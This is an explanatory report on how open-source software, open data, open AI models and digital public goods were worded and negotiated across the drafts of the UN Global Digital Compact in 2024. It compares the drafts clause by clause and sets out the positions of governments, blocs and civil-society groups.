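# Open-source AI, open data and digital public goods in the Global Digital Compact negotiations

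## The Compact, its negotiators and the meaning of digital public goods

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding international agreement on digital cooperation. The United Nations General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data governance and artificial intelligence (AI). The official text, *Global Digital Compact*, limits its commitments to the "non-military domain".

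Several of those commitments concern technology that anyone may use and adapt: open-source software, open data, open AI models and digital public goods, a broader category that includes the other three. Their wording changed between the first draft in April 2024 and the final text in September, but their central list dates back to a 2020 UN report.

The Compact is part of resolution 79/1, the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which passed without a vote, so there is no tally of who favoured it. Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions addressed to governments on a subject like this one are recommendations, and no government signed or ratified the Compact as it would a treaty. A 2025 policy brief from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, describes the Compact as at best a statement of what member states aspire to. A government that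 ignores a commitment breaks a political promise but faces no court case. The wording still matters because diplomats reuse agreed phrases in later resolutions and UN agencies cite them when they plan programmes.

The process began in 2020, when UN member states marked the organization's 75th anniversary with a declaration of twelve commitments. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* web page reproduces one of them, "We will improve digital cooperation." The passage covered affordable access, trust and security but did not mention open source. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a compact in his 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, to set common principles for keeping the digital world "open, free and secure", according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* page. He wanted companies and civil society to take part alongside governments, but it was governments that negotiated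 the compact.

### Who wrote the drafts and who could speak

For UN negotiations like this one, the president of the General Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to chair the meetings and write the text. Rwanda and Sweden took the role in October 2022, and Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* section, the co-facilitators held consultations from January to June 2023, including eight thematic sessions. The 14 June session was about "global digital commons", and its agenda included digital public goods. The co-facilitators circulated an outline in February 2024 and took comments until 8 March. On 1 April they issued the zero draft, the text on which line-by-line negotiation starts.

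The covering letters to the drafts give some evidence of where the wording came from. Milambo and Eneström (2024), the ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden, wrote that the zero draft drew on oral and written contributions from the informal consultations, in which non-governmental groups had also taken part. Six weeks later, presenting the first revision, Eneström and Milambo (2024) credited only "Member States and observers" (observers are non-members admitted to the talks, such as the European Union). They did not say in either letter which government had asked for what. Readers can therefore compare two drafts to see which phrases were added or removed, but they need a government's own statement to know who wanted a change, and even then they cannot be certain that the statement caused it.

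Companies, campaigners and technical bodies had separate online meetings. For the session of 24 April 2024, Eneström and Milambo (2024) gave three minutes to speakers for groups and coalitions and two minutes to everyone else, "as time permits", with the limits "mechanically enforced". Their invitation allowed states to listen in but did not oblige them to act on what they heard. Written submissions could be longer, and by then the co-facilitators had received over 550, representing more than 6,000 entities, and had put them online for delegations to read. The DNS Research Federation (2024), which studies the internet's naming system, complained after one consultation that a string of two-minute statements left no room for debate. That seems a fair description of the meetings, but the co-facilitators' letters do not make clear how much influence the written submissions had.

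### The silence procedure

The co-facilitators used a silence procedure to close a text, under which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by the deadline. The General Assembly adopted this method in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting. Under the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the president sends a draft to every member state with a deadline at least 72 hours away. If no state objects, a second letter confirms adoption. A state that accepts the text but dislikes part of it may file an explanation of its position, which does not change the text. A state that cannot accept the text writes to the president, who informs all member states that silence has been broken and may send the draft back for more consultations. A revised draft can go through the same steps.

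In 2020 silence meant formal adoption, but in the Compact talks it meant only that negotiators had finished with the text, which the Assembly would still have to adopt at the summit. *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, reports that the co-facilitators sent out the third revision on Friday 12 July and gave states until 3 p.m. New York time the following Tuesday to object. Several delegations did. Veni Markovski of ICANN explained on a mailing list that only the passages under objection would be reopened, and that the new talks would take place "among member states only".

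If one government objects to paragraph 12 of a seventy-paragraph draft, only that paragraph is reopened. The other sixty-nine are closed, including any that a dozen governments disliked but let pass. Silence is therefore weak evidence of support, since a delegation may approve of a sentence or may be saving its objections for something it cares about more. The procedure also made the talks harder to follow from outside. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July, noted that the third revision, unlike the earlier ones, had not been made public, so the signatories were commenting on a document they had no official way to read.

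### Open source, open data and open models

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share its code. One example is Linux, the operating system at the core of Android phones. Open data is data that anyone may use, reuse and share, such as city bus timetables published for route-planning apps and others to use.

Digital public goods are a broader class of openly available resources meant to serve development. Wikipedia is a familiar example, since anybody may read, copy and adapt its articles. T20 Brasil's *Governing Digital Public Infrastructure as a Commons* (2024) counts it, along with Linux, among public goods that communities govern as digital commons. The term comes from economics, where a public good is something, like street lighting, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. Software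 meets the first condition by nature, but it meets the second only if its owner chooses an open licence.

Digital public infrastructure is a separate concept, meaning shared systems, such as those for identity or payments, on which other services run. One example is Brazil's Pix, which lets people pay one another instantly by phone. Pix is infrastructure because banks, shops and public offices can all rely on it, and this does not require open code. A government can buy proprietary software for such a system or build it from digital public goods, which make the system easier to inspect and to share with other countries.

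AI models fit these categories less easily, because a model has several parts and a developer can release some and keep the rest. For example, a developer might train a model to recognise crop diseases from 100,000 labelled photographs. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match the labels. If the developer publishes only the weights and the code needed to run the model, an agriculture ministry can use it on its own computers and train it further on local pictures.

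Suppose the ministry's model then starts to mistake a cassava virus for drought damage. With the weights alone, the ministry can measure the error and may be able to reduce it by further training, but it cannot check the training data for the cause. If it also had the training code and photographs, its staff might discover that 300 cassava pictures were mislabelled, correct the labels and retrain the model from scratch. They could also check whether the farmers in the pictures had agreed to appear. However, publishing the photographs would make the developer more open at the expense of the privacy of anyone who had not agreed.

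"Open AI model" can describe a release that lets users run and adapt a model, or one that also lets them audit and rebuild it. UN bodies were still working through such questions two years after the summit. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) has a section on openness and licensing, which includes what different groups think the definition should require.

### The definition in the 2020 Roadmap

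The UN's interest in digital public goods dates from the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres convened in 2018 with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as chairs. In recommendation 1B of its June 2019 report, the panel proposed that a broad alliance involving the UN create a platform for sharing digital public goods and pooling data sets. Guterres responded in May 2020 with the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), document A/74/821, usually known as the Roadmap.

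He argued there that the internet had begun with an open-source ethos but that the share of it that was open and public had since fallen considerably, though he gave no figure. He wrote that copyright and proprietary systems often kept useful tools out of reach, especially in poorer countries. His best evidence was the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, where he said insights from shared, aggregated data had been crucial to containment. He also conceded that openness was not enough, because a country needs money and support to use even a suitable open-source tool widely.

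The definition is in footnote 18, which first lists "open-source software, open data, open artificial intelligence models, open standards and open content". The UN was therefore including open AI models in its definition nearly four years before the Compact's zero draft. The footnote also requires that the goods "adhere to privacy and other applicable international and domestic laws", as well as to standards and best practices, and that they "do no harm". An openly licensed program for identifying people at protests would qualify as open-source software but could well fail to meet these conditions.

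Guterres repeated the list in his conclusions, where he called on governments, companies and the UN itself to promote all five kinds of open technology. He did not explain in either place what makes an AI model open, or mention weights, code or training data. Governments had not negotiated the wording, because the Roadmap was his own report to the General Assembly. At least one text that states adopted, a General Assembly resolution on information technology for development, did include the list. Civic Tech Field Guide's *A UN resolution in favor of ICTs for Sustainable Development* reproduces a version in which digital public goods "may include" the five items. That wording is looser than a definition, and the version omits the duty to do no harm.

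The alliance that the panel had asked for already existed when the Roadmap came out. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGA Strategy 2021-2026*, the governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, the UN children's fund UNICEF and the Indian software industry group iSPIRT founded it in December 2019 in response to recommendation 1B. Its board has since grown to include Germany's development ministry and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), according to the Alliance's *Who We Are*. UN agencies thus help run the Alliance, but it is a partnership that the General Assembly does not control.

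Its main instrument is the Digital Public Goods Standard, which turns the Roadmap's general language into checks on individual products. Applicants must show, among other things, that the product has an approved open licence, a clear owner and documentation good enough for others to use the product, and that its makers have taken steps to protect privacy and prevent harm. They must also show that the product is relevant to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Footnote 18 has no such requirement, though Guterres wrote about the goals in the surrounding paragraphs. A longer definition that includes support for the goals has become common in UN work. *Digital Public Goods and Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development* (Vitagliano, 2025), a presentation for UNDP, uses it.

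### What Guterres proposed in 2023

In May 2023, while the consultations were under way, Guterres set out his own plan for the Compact in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). Digital public infrastructure was now the most prominent topic. He asked member states to agree on design principles and definitions for it, to maintain a global repository of experience with it, and to set aside an agreed percentage of development aid for digital transformation. For digital public goods he proposed little beyond exchanging best practices. He did not define them, and in one passage he moved from infrastructure to "these public goods" as if the two were the same. The brief does not mention open AI models, and its proposals on AI concern safety, human control and a new advisory body.

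He was more exact about data. He wanted 90 per cent of the data for tracking the Sustainable Development Goals to be publicly accessible by 2030, and a global online collection of open environmental data with licences and quality standards. He also called for investment in "data commons" that would pool data, computing infrastructure and expertise across borders. Such a commons need not be open to everyone. Hospitals, for example, might pool patient records under common rules and still keep everyone else out. Much useful data has an owner, and where he proposed common standards for the quality and use of data, he added that they should fully respect intellectual property rights.

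The most contentious proposal in the United Nations brief, an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, had little to do with openness. Governments, companies and civil society would use the forum to review progress on the Compact. Technical organisations already had the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to anyone, and ICANN welcomed the co-facilitators' decision to leave the new forum out of the zero draft.

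## April to June 2024: AI models enter the draft

The outline that the co-facilitators circulated in February 2024 did not mention digital public goods or open source. The Digital Public Goods Alliance pointed out the gap in a blog post of 5 March, *Co-shaping our Digital Future* (2024), and asked readers to send comments before the deadline three days later. The zero draft, which the president of the General Assembly sent to governments on 1 April (Francis, 2024), covered the subject under its own heading, "Digital public goods and infrastructure".

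The co-facilitators revised that draft twice by the end of June. They added AI models to the list of digital public goods, extended the main commitment to data and AI systems, and brought in open training data. They removed the reference to the Digital Public Goods Standard and the promise of data commons.

Eneström and Milambo did not explain any of these changes in their letters. When they sent the first revision (Rev. 1) on 15 May, they mentioned written comments and a first reading on 2 and 3 May, and said that many delegations had found the zero draft a solid basis for negotiation. On 3 June, they wrote only that a second reading on 6 and 7 June would inform the next version (Eneström and Milambo, 2024).

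The same promise often has a different paragraph number in different drafts, because the co-facilitators kept adding text around it.

| Subject | Zero draft, 1 April | Rev. 1, 15 May | Rev. 2, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of digital public goods | 13: software, platforms, data, standards, content | 14: adds AI models | 14: same list |
| Commitment to develop them | 15(a): software, platforms, standards | 17(a): no change | 17(a): adds data and AI systems |
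| Digital Public Goods Standard | 15(c): states recognise it | absent | absent |
| Pledge to increase investment | 15(f): infrastructure only | 17(e): adds digital public goods | 17(e): same scope |
| Open data | 37: open data and data commons | 40: no change | 40: "open data initiatives" |
| Partnerships on AI skills | 49(d): "commit" | 56: "encourage" | 58: "encourage"; adds open AI models, open training data and compute |

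### The zero draft

In paragraph 13 of the United Nations zero draft, the co-facilitators described digital public goods as open-source "software, platforms, data, standards and content" that people can freely use and adapt. Guterres's 2020 Roadmap had a similar list, but it included open AI models and left out platforms. Paragraph 13 also lacks the Roadmap's conditions on privacy and harm. An openly licensed program for identifying protesters would therefore fit the new description, though it might not qualify under the Roadmap.

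Paragraph 15(a) would commit states to "develop, disseminate and maintain" safe and secure open-source software, platforms and standards. It omits data and content, although paragraph 13 lists both as digital public goods. A government that published its rainfall records, for example, would be producing a digital public good that the commitment in paragraph 15(a) would not cover.

Paragraph 15(c) committed states to recognise "the digital public goods standard" as an enabler of investment and cooperation. The co-facilitators did not name the Digital Public Goods Alliance, but the phrase matches the title of its Standard. Version 1.0, published in the Alliance's *Setting a standard for digital public goods*, already covered AI models. Recognition would have filled some of the gaps in paragraph 13, which has no counterpart to the Standard's checks on privacy and harm.

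The Alliance was especially strict about AI in 2024. While it consulted experts on how to assess models, it accepted only those with fully open licences for both data and software, according to its *Open AI Guide*. It also rejected models that used personal data unless it could easily resolve the privacy concerns. Paragraph 15(c) would not have obliged any government to apply these rules, but a development agency could have cited the paragraph when asking grant applicants to meet the Standard.

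Paragraph 37 contained the promise on data: "We will enable open data and data commons". A commons need not be open. For example, 400 farmers who pool soil measurements and decide together who may see them can keep everyone else out. In a 2024 commentary for the South Centre, Anita Gurumurthy and colleagues from the advocacy group IT for Change objected that the zero draft had no concrete proposals for governing such commons. The criticism is fair, because shared decisions about access distinguish a commons from an ordinary database. Under paragraph 40(d), states would also create data commons for environmental and other development goals.

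In the zero draft, the co-facilitators were more cautious about statistics for the Sustainable Development Goals than Guterres, who had set a target of 90 per cent public access. In paragraph 40(b) they proposed a 50 per cent increase in the data available for monitoring the goals, which a government could achieve with figures that only its own officials see. In paragraph 39 they promised to increase public availability, but without a numerical target. They kept this arrangement in both revisions.

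### "We recognize", "we encourage" and "we commit"

The force of each clause depends on its opening verb. "We recognize" introduces a statement that governments agree is true or important. A government can recognize that digital public goods empower societies without promising to do anything about it.

"We encourage" expresses support for an action without making anyone responsible for it. If states encourage partnerships on AI training and none form, no state has broken a commitment.

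"We commit" is the strongest of the three. The part on digital public goods uses the full phrase "We commit by 2030 to", which sets a deadline for the promise, though it is still a political one. The paragraph on open data uses "We will", which also promises action but sets no date.

The strength of each commitment also depends on its verb. In paragraph 15(c), states would commit to "recognise" the Standard, which they could do simply by adopting the text. In paragraph 15(g), they would commit to "encourage" partnerships. The verbs in 15(a), "develop, disseminate and maintain", require more work, but the paragraph sets no quantity. A government that had paid for a single open-source program could claim to have kept the commitment, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. On internet access, by contrast, the co-facilitators set a goal of basic broadband for less than 2 per cent of the average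 income of the poorest 40 per cent of people, a figure that outsiders could check in 2030.

### Rev. 1: AI models appear and the Standard disappears

AI models first appear in paragraph 14 of the United Nations text of 15 May, between data and standards in the list of digital public goods. The addition brings the category closer to the Roadmap. States would have agreed that AI models can be digital public goods without promising to develop any, because the new sentence begins "We recognize" and the co-facilitators did not change the promise to develop open technology, now in paragraph 17(a).

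In the South Centre commentary, Gurumurthy and colleagues had read the zero draft as equating digital public goods with the items it listed. Rev. 1 instead says that the goods "include" those items, which leaves room for others.

In Rev. 1, the co-facilitators dropped the recognition of the Standard and put no other test in its place. This narrows the commitment, especially for AI. For example, a company could publish the weights of a medical model under an open licence but withhold the patient records used to train it. Because hospitals could use and adapt the model, the company could cite paragraph 14 and call it a digital public good. Under its rules at the time, the Alliance would have refused the application because the training data had no open licence. Rev. 1 names AI models, which the zero draft did not, but it omits the reference to a standard that would have set stricter conditions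 for them. The Alliance could still apply its Standard to anyone who sought its approval, whether or not the Compact mentioned it.

The investment pledge changed in two ways. The zero draft would have committed states to "increase and strategically reallocate" funding for digital public infrastructure, which need not be open. Paragraph 17(e) of Rev. 1 extends the funding to "digital public goods and infrastructure", so a grant to the volunteers who maintain an open-source payments program would now count in its own right. Rev. 1 also drops "strategically reallocate", so governments would no longer promise to move existing money towards this work. It does not divide the funds between the two purposes, and a finance ministry could spend nearly all the increase on a proprietary identity system.

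The co-facilitators made a smaller change of the same kind in paragraph 17(f). States would now encourage partnerships that use digital public goods and infrastructure for the development goals, where the zero draft had referred only to "technology".

Elsewhere the verbs became weaker. Paragraph 49(d) of the zero draft would have committed states to more AI capacity-building, meaning help with the skills and resources that a country needs to use AI, including international partnerships for training programmes and model development. In Rev. 1 the partnerships are in paragraph 56, which begins "We encourage". The zero draft did not mention openness in this passage, so the change in May did not weaken any commitment on open AI. But when the co-facilitators added open models and training data to the clause a month later, it no longer contained a commitment.

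References to data commons also began to disappear from the draft in May. The co-facilitators kept the term in the general commitment, now paragraph 40, but replaced it with "shared data sets" in the commitment on environmental data, now paragraph 43(d). A shared data set can belong to one ministry that lets others see it. The new wording therefore covers more arrangements, but joint control is no longer part of the commitment.

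Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) lists the wider investment pledge among the main changes in Rev. 1, but not the addition of AI models or the removal of the Standard.

### Rev. 2: a wider commitment and open training data

The co-facilitators had planned to present the new United Nations draft, Rev. 2, on 20 June, but it is dated 26 June. It widened the scope of the text more than any other change in the three months. In paragraph 17(a), states would commit to develop, disseminate and maintain open-source "software, platforms, data, AI systems and standards". Data and AI had moved from a statement that states only recognised to a commitment to act by 2030. The government with the rainfall records could now count publishing them towards the commitment. Paragraph 14 still listed content, such as openly licensed textbooks, but 17(a) did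 not.

The co-facilitators wrote "AI models" in paragraph 14 and "AI systems" in 17(a), and defined neither. In technical usage, a model is the trained component and a system is the whole product built around it. For example, a model that recognises crop diseases is part of a system that includes the phone app that sends it farmers' photographs and displays the answers. A commitment to open systems could therefore require more than a commitment to open models, since the app's code would have to be open too.

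In paragraph 14, states would now recognise that digital public goods "can facilitate digital cooperation and investment". The zero draft had attributed this benefit to the Standard, but the new phrase did not restore the reference to it. The co-facilitators also cut Rev. 1's statement that digital public goods support the development of digital public infrastructure, and moved the words about delivering services at scale to paragraph 15, which already dealt with infrastructure. These changes loosened the connection between the two but did not reduce the funding on offer. The pledge in paragraph 17(e) still covered both, and paragraph 16, which had mentioned the need for investment only in infrastructure, now included digital public goods.

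The general promise on data became narrower. In paragraph 40, states would now enable "open data initiatives" for all stakeholders, and data commons no longer appear anywhere in the draft. The text no longer covers the 400 farmers who pool their soil measurements unless they open the data to the public. The word "initiatives" also weakens the commitment on open data, because an initiative can be a pilot project or a website that closes after a year. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) recorded the removal of data commons from this paragraph.

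Digital Watch also noticed that intellectual property appeared for the first time, in paragraph 38(c), where states would commit to giving people more control over how their data is used, partly through legal protection for privacy and intellectual property. An author whose books are in a training data set could cite this paragraph to oppose their release, although it does not directly change the promise on open data.

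Open training data enters the negotiations in paragraph 58. States would encourage partnerships that increase access to "open AI models and systems, open training data and compute", where compute means the processing power needed to train and run models. The list includes what the agriculture ministry with the faulty cassava model would need to find the cause of its errors. But the clause begins "We encourage" and concerns access, so no developer would have to release anything. A university could act on it by showing students where to download existing models and giving them time on a computing cluster.

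### What "open-source" applies to

In paragraph 17(a) of Rev. 2, "open-source" appears once, before "software", the first of five nouns. It may describe all five or only "software". If it describes all five, states would commit to developing open-source AI systems. Otherwise, they would commit to AI systems that are safe, secure and good for society. A company could build and sell such systems while keeping every part secret.

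How the clause was read mattered less in April, when it covered only software, platforms and standards. By late June, the reading could decide whether helping to develop a closed diagnostic tool counted toward a health ministry's commitment on AI systems.

The usual meaning of "open-source" favours the narrow reading. Source code is what programmers write, so "open-source software" is a normal phrase and "open-source data" is odd. The UN also knew how to avoid the ambiguity. *Promoting open-source solutions for a more equitable world*, its web page on the Roadmap, gives each noun its own adjective: open data, open artificial intelligence models, open standards. The co-facilitators wrote "open" before both "AI models" and "training data" in paragraph 58, and "open standards" in 17(b), directly below the ambiguous clause.

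The context is probably the better guide, and it favours the broad reading. The clause comes under the heading of digital public goods and digital public infrastructure, and its nouns nearly repeat the list in paragraph 14, where the goods are things that "can be freely used and adapted". A promise to develop "data" of any kind, open or closed, would also make little sense in this part of the text. But 17(a) contains neither the words about free use and adaptation nor the term "digital public goods", so a government could reasonably argue for the narrow reading.

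Even on the broad reading, Rev. 2 does not specify how much of an AI system must be open. The co-facilitators listed open training data separately from open AI models in paragraph 58, which implied that a model could be open while its training data stayed closed. The Alliance later took the opposite view. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) explain that its Standard now requires open training data as well as open code and weights. They concede that this excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data.

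## What governments, blocs and civil society asked for

The February outline left out digital public goods, and several governments asked for them to be added. On 29 February 2024 Marvin Ikondere, a Ugandan diplomat speaking for the G77 and China, urged the co-facilitators to mention them "alongside digital public infrastructure", according to G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024). Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) lists similar requests that day from the Small States Group, the EU, the Baltic states, Mexico and Nigeria. The zero draft then gave digital public goods and digital public infrastructure a joint heading. Presenting the draft on 5 April, Eneström said that many inputs had called for recognition of digital public goods, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). This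 is the best-documented case of a request that changed the text, although at least six governments and groups had made it, so the change cannot be credited to any one of them.

Other changes are harder to trace. Governments sent written comments through a UN portal for delegates, so the public record consists mainly of speeches. Digital Watch used AI to transcribe or summarise several sessions, and the results contain errors. Its *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024), for instance, has Uganda speaking for "the G7 nations" instead of the G77. These records are reliable enough to show which subjects a delegation raised, but the absence of a phrase is weak evidence that the delegation didn't use it.

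The table covers the sessions of 29 February and 5 April. A dash means that Digital Watch recorded no request on the subject.

| Government or bloc | Digital public goods and open source | Technology transfer | Digital public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | Promote digital public goods and protect them from unfair practices | More of it, with fewer conditions | Mention it together with digital public goods |
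| European Union | Promote digital commons | — | Promote it |
| United States | Treat digital public goods as separate from infrastructure | Voluntary, on mutually agreed terms | Support it, with safeguards |
| China, speaking for itself | — | More for developing countries | — |
| India | Develop open-source platforms | — | Support it; offers its own systems as a model |
| Russia | — | More for developing countries | — |
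| Small States Group | Promote digital public goods; consider benefits and risks of open-source AI | — | — |

### Open source and public infrastructure

The United States and India both supported digital public infrastructure but linked it to open source differently. On 5 April the American delegate wanted the Compact to clarify that infrastructure and digital public goods were "related but separate approaches". India's delegate welcomed the attention to infrastructure, "especially to develop safe, secure open source platforms", and offered India's shared digital systems as a model for other countries.

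In the American view, a government that buys a proprietary payment system has still invested in digital public infrastructure. If infrastructure meant open-source platforms, as India's remark suggests, the same purchase might not count. In Rev. 1, the co-facilitators put infrastructure and public goods into a single funding pledge, which made the American distinction between the two less clear. They made it clearer in Rev. 2 by deleting the statement that digital public goods support the development of infrastructure. Both revisions kept the open-source platforms that India had praised, but in a commitment that did not mention infrastructure.

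The United States also asked for "appropriate safeguards to respect intellectual property rights", as a way to promote innovation. Rev. 2 added intellectual property to the paragraph about people's control over their own data. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, wanted it removed. It argued in its *Global Digital Compact Rev.2 Matrix* (2024) that intellectual property did not fit in a paragraph about protecting individuals. The American delegate had not asked for it to go in that paragraph, so the change may have come from someone else.

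### Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms"

The G77 talked far more about technology transfer than about openness. The phrase "open source" does not appear in its statements of 12 February, 29 February, 5 April or 16 May. In the 12 February statement, the G77 called for transfer "on favorable terms for developing countries", an end to technological monopoly, and an international framework that would give poorer countries preferential access to advanced technologies. It also mentioned access to digital public goods, as one item in a long list.

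The United States wanted any technology transfer to be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, which means that the technology's owner may set a price or refuse. The co-facilitators adopted both conditions in paragraph 17 of the zero draft, which Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) reproduces. On 5 April the G77 said that "excessive caveating" beyond the 2030 Agenda, the UN's existing development plan, was unacceptable. In May it acknowledged an effort to include several of its key points in Rev. 1, but did not say whether technology transfer was among them.

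An open licence avoids part of this dispute because the owner has already given everyone permission. A health ministry that wants to adapt a proprietary system for patient records has to negotiate with the company that owns it. With an open-source system, the ministry can download the code and start work, although it still needs to find and pay people who understand the code. Digital public goods could therefore give the G77 some of what it wanted without negotiating terms, but not access to technologies that their owners chose to keep closed, which include many of the most valuable ones.

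China, Russia and the African Group also asked for technology and help with using it, but their recorded statements contain nothing specific on open source. China wanted developing countries to have "full and equal access" to AI technologies, and on data it spoke of orderly flows that comply with national laws. It also endorsed the G77's request on digital public goods by aligning itself with the bloc on 29 February. Russia wanted training, funding and infrastructure for developing countries, as well as accountability standards to stop digital corporations from becoming monopolies. It saw no urgent need for supranational bodies to regulate AI. Botswana, speaking for the African Group on 12 February, stressed finance, technology transfer, data governance and national sovereignty. These requests don't amount to a position for or against openness, because a government can want more AI technology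 without caring how it is licensed. Nigeria, a member of the African Group, specifically asked for digital public goods in its own statement.

### Open data and open-source AI

Two participants raised open-source AI before it was in any draft. On 29 February, the Small States Group wanted the Compact to examine how to promote innovation that maximises the benefits of AI, including open-source AI, while addressing the risks. The United Arab Emirates wanted support for both the governance of AI applications and innovation in open-source AI. The year before, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2023) had listed "open AI libraries" among the digital commons, along with open-source software, open data, open standards and open content.

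Rev. 1 added AI models to the list, which moved the text towards all three. However, the Small States Group and the Emirates had spoken of AI policy in general, and an AI library is usually a collection of reusable code, not a trained model. Guterres's 2020 Roadmap had already listed "open artificial intelligence models", so the co-facilitators could have taken the idea from there without any government's prompting. On 5 April, Singapore spoke for the Small States Group in a statement that 55 countries aligned with. It asked for more ambition in the Compact but did not mention open-source AI again.

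Australia was the most cautious of the governments that discussed openness directly. Its delegate recognised "significant benefits" from sharing data and developing open-source models, but wanted the commitments on digital public goods, infrastructure and data commons to include specific actions against security risks and poor data quality. Over the next two drafts the co-facilitators removed data commons altogether, which left Australia with less to worry about but was not the remedy it had proposed. A ministry that publishes hospital statistics still has to check that they are accurate and don't identify patients, whether or not the Compact mentions a commons.

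Colombia wanted the Compact to protect digital public goods and open data sources from "unfair and monopoly-like practices", and to distribute the benefits of data fairly. The G77 also asked for protection from such practices, in similar words. Neither defined an unfair practice, but an example might be a company that builds a paid forecasting service on a poor country's free weather records and gives nothing back. Ordinary open licences allow this because they let anyone use the data, including companies, so preventing it would have meant attaching conditions to openness. The co-facilitators kept the zero draft's promise on open data unchanged in Rev. 1, with no such conditions.

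They did respond to a broader version of the same concern. On 5 April the EU had called for stronger language on the concentration of power in the digital economy, which several campaign groups had also wanted. Rev. 1 acknowledged concentrations of technological capacity and market power in its opening part.

Vietnam found the zero draft's commitments on digital public goods encouraging, and Guatemala wanted countries to share good practice on open data. The United Kingdom welcomed efforts to make responsible data more available but doubted that the UN should pursue common definitions and standards for data.

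The EU did not say whether it supported the much wider commitment on open technology in Rev. 2. Its ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, responded on 1 July to the draft, which was dated 26 June. According to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024), he regretted weaker language on human rights, defended the role of non-governmental groups in digital governance and questioned a proposed AI fund. He did not mention open source, but he said the EU was still studying the text.

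### The General Assembly's two AI resolutions

During these talks, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States led the first, in March 2024, and China led the second, in early July. More than 120 countries sponsored the American text, which China supported, and more than 140 sponsored the Chinese one, according to *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024), a report for the development news service Devex.

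The American resolution concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It also called on states to stop using AI systems that they could not operate in compliance with human rights law, a passage that Global Partners Digital wanted the Compact to build on. The Chinese resolution focused on the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. The United States had misgivings at first, and to win its support China gave more weight to human rights, removed criticism of unilateral sanctions and changed a provision on the UN's central role in AI governance. None of the concessions that Lynch describes concerned open source or open data, so they are not evidence that the two countries disagreed about openness.

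Several delegations treated the March resolution as a starting point for the Compact. The United States wanted negotiators to build on the resolution's consensus. The French-speaking countries cited it to support their request that developers take multilingualism into account in training data. A developer could meet that request without publishing the data.

### Rights groups and technical organisations

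In March, the Digital Public Goods Alliance asked for comments on the outline. The zero draft covered digital public goods and referred to the Alliance's Standard. Rev. 1 still covered digital public goods but dropped the reference to the Standard.

Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that works on technology policy, accepted the zero draft's promise to develop open-source software, platforms and standards. It proposed only one change there, replacing "multistakeholder cooperation" with "a multistakeholder approach", which it considered a firmer guarantee of a role for groups outside government. Its larger amendments concerned infrastructure. Under the draft, states would agree on safeguards that "can be adopted" and tailored to each society. Global Partners Digital wanted safeguards that respected human rights and that governments "should" adopt before putting a system into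 use. For an identity system, this would mean checking for surveillance risks before enrolling millions of people. The group also wanted new funding to come with help for legal and regulatory institutions.

The Internet Society did not comment on the part about digital public goods in its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), which covers selected paragraphs, or in its review of Rev. 2. The closest topic it raised was open technical standards. It warned the UN against duplicating the work of existing bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for web pages.

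The Internet Society also wanted to delete a sentence in Rev. 2 that blamed uncoordinated data governance for "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it". It argued that countries already agreed fairly well on the core principles of data protection. IT for Change, the Indian advocacy group whose members had criticised the zero draft's treatment of data commons, saw those concentrations as the main problem.

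### IT for Change's objection: who has the computers?

In their South Centre commentary of April 2024, Anita Gurumurthy and her colleagues at IT for Change argued that open-source goods would not change who is able to innovate, and that digital public goods were not "automatic enablers of inclusive innovation". They pointed out that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the market value of the world's largest digital platforms. For countries without enough computing power, the zero draft proposed applying existing AI models to local data and forming partnerships on digital public goods. Gurumurthy and her colleagues accepted that adapting foreign models might be sensible in the short run, but they wanted countries to develop the capacity to build their own, with public money and public control of core infrastructure.

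The market value of platforms is an indirect measure, since it does not show how many computers a country has or how well its researchers can use them. But the general point is hard to dispute, because people who are free to copy an open model may still lack the processors needed to train the next one.

However, openness does reduce how much computing a country needs. Suppose a university in Ghana wants software that transcribes Twi, a local language. Training a large speech model from scratch might require thousands of specialised processors for weeks. If another developer has published a suitable model, the university can adapt it with recordings of Twi on a few machines. If the developer later stops publishing new versions, the university can keep using its copy, but it would lack the means to build a successor. It also never had a say in which languages the developer prioritised. So the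 objection is right about independence, but it understates how much a country can do with a model that someone else has paid to train.

A later critique in Bot Populi, an online publication on digital justice, describes local developers losing out to Meta, which had announced a model that could translate 200 languages, 54 of them African. Local organisations such as Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in several languages, including Amharic and two dialects of Twi, but the announcement still drove investors away from local firms. A better product may therefore not protect a small developer from a large one. The critique does not isolate the effect of openness, though, and a closed translation service from Meta might have deterred investors just as much.

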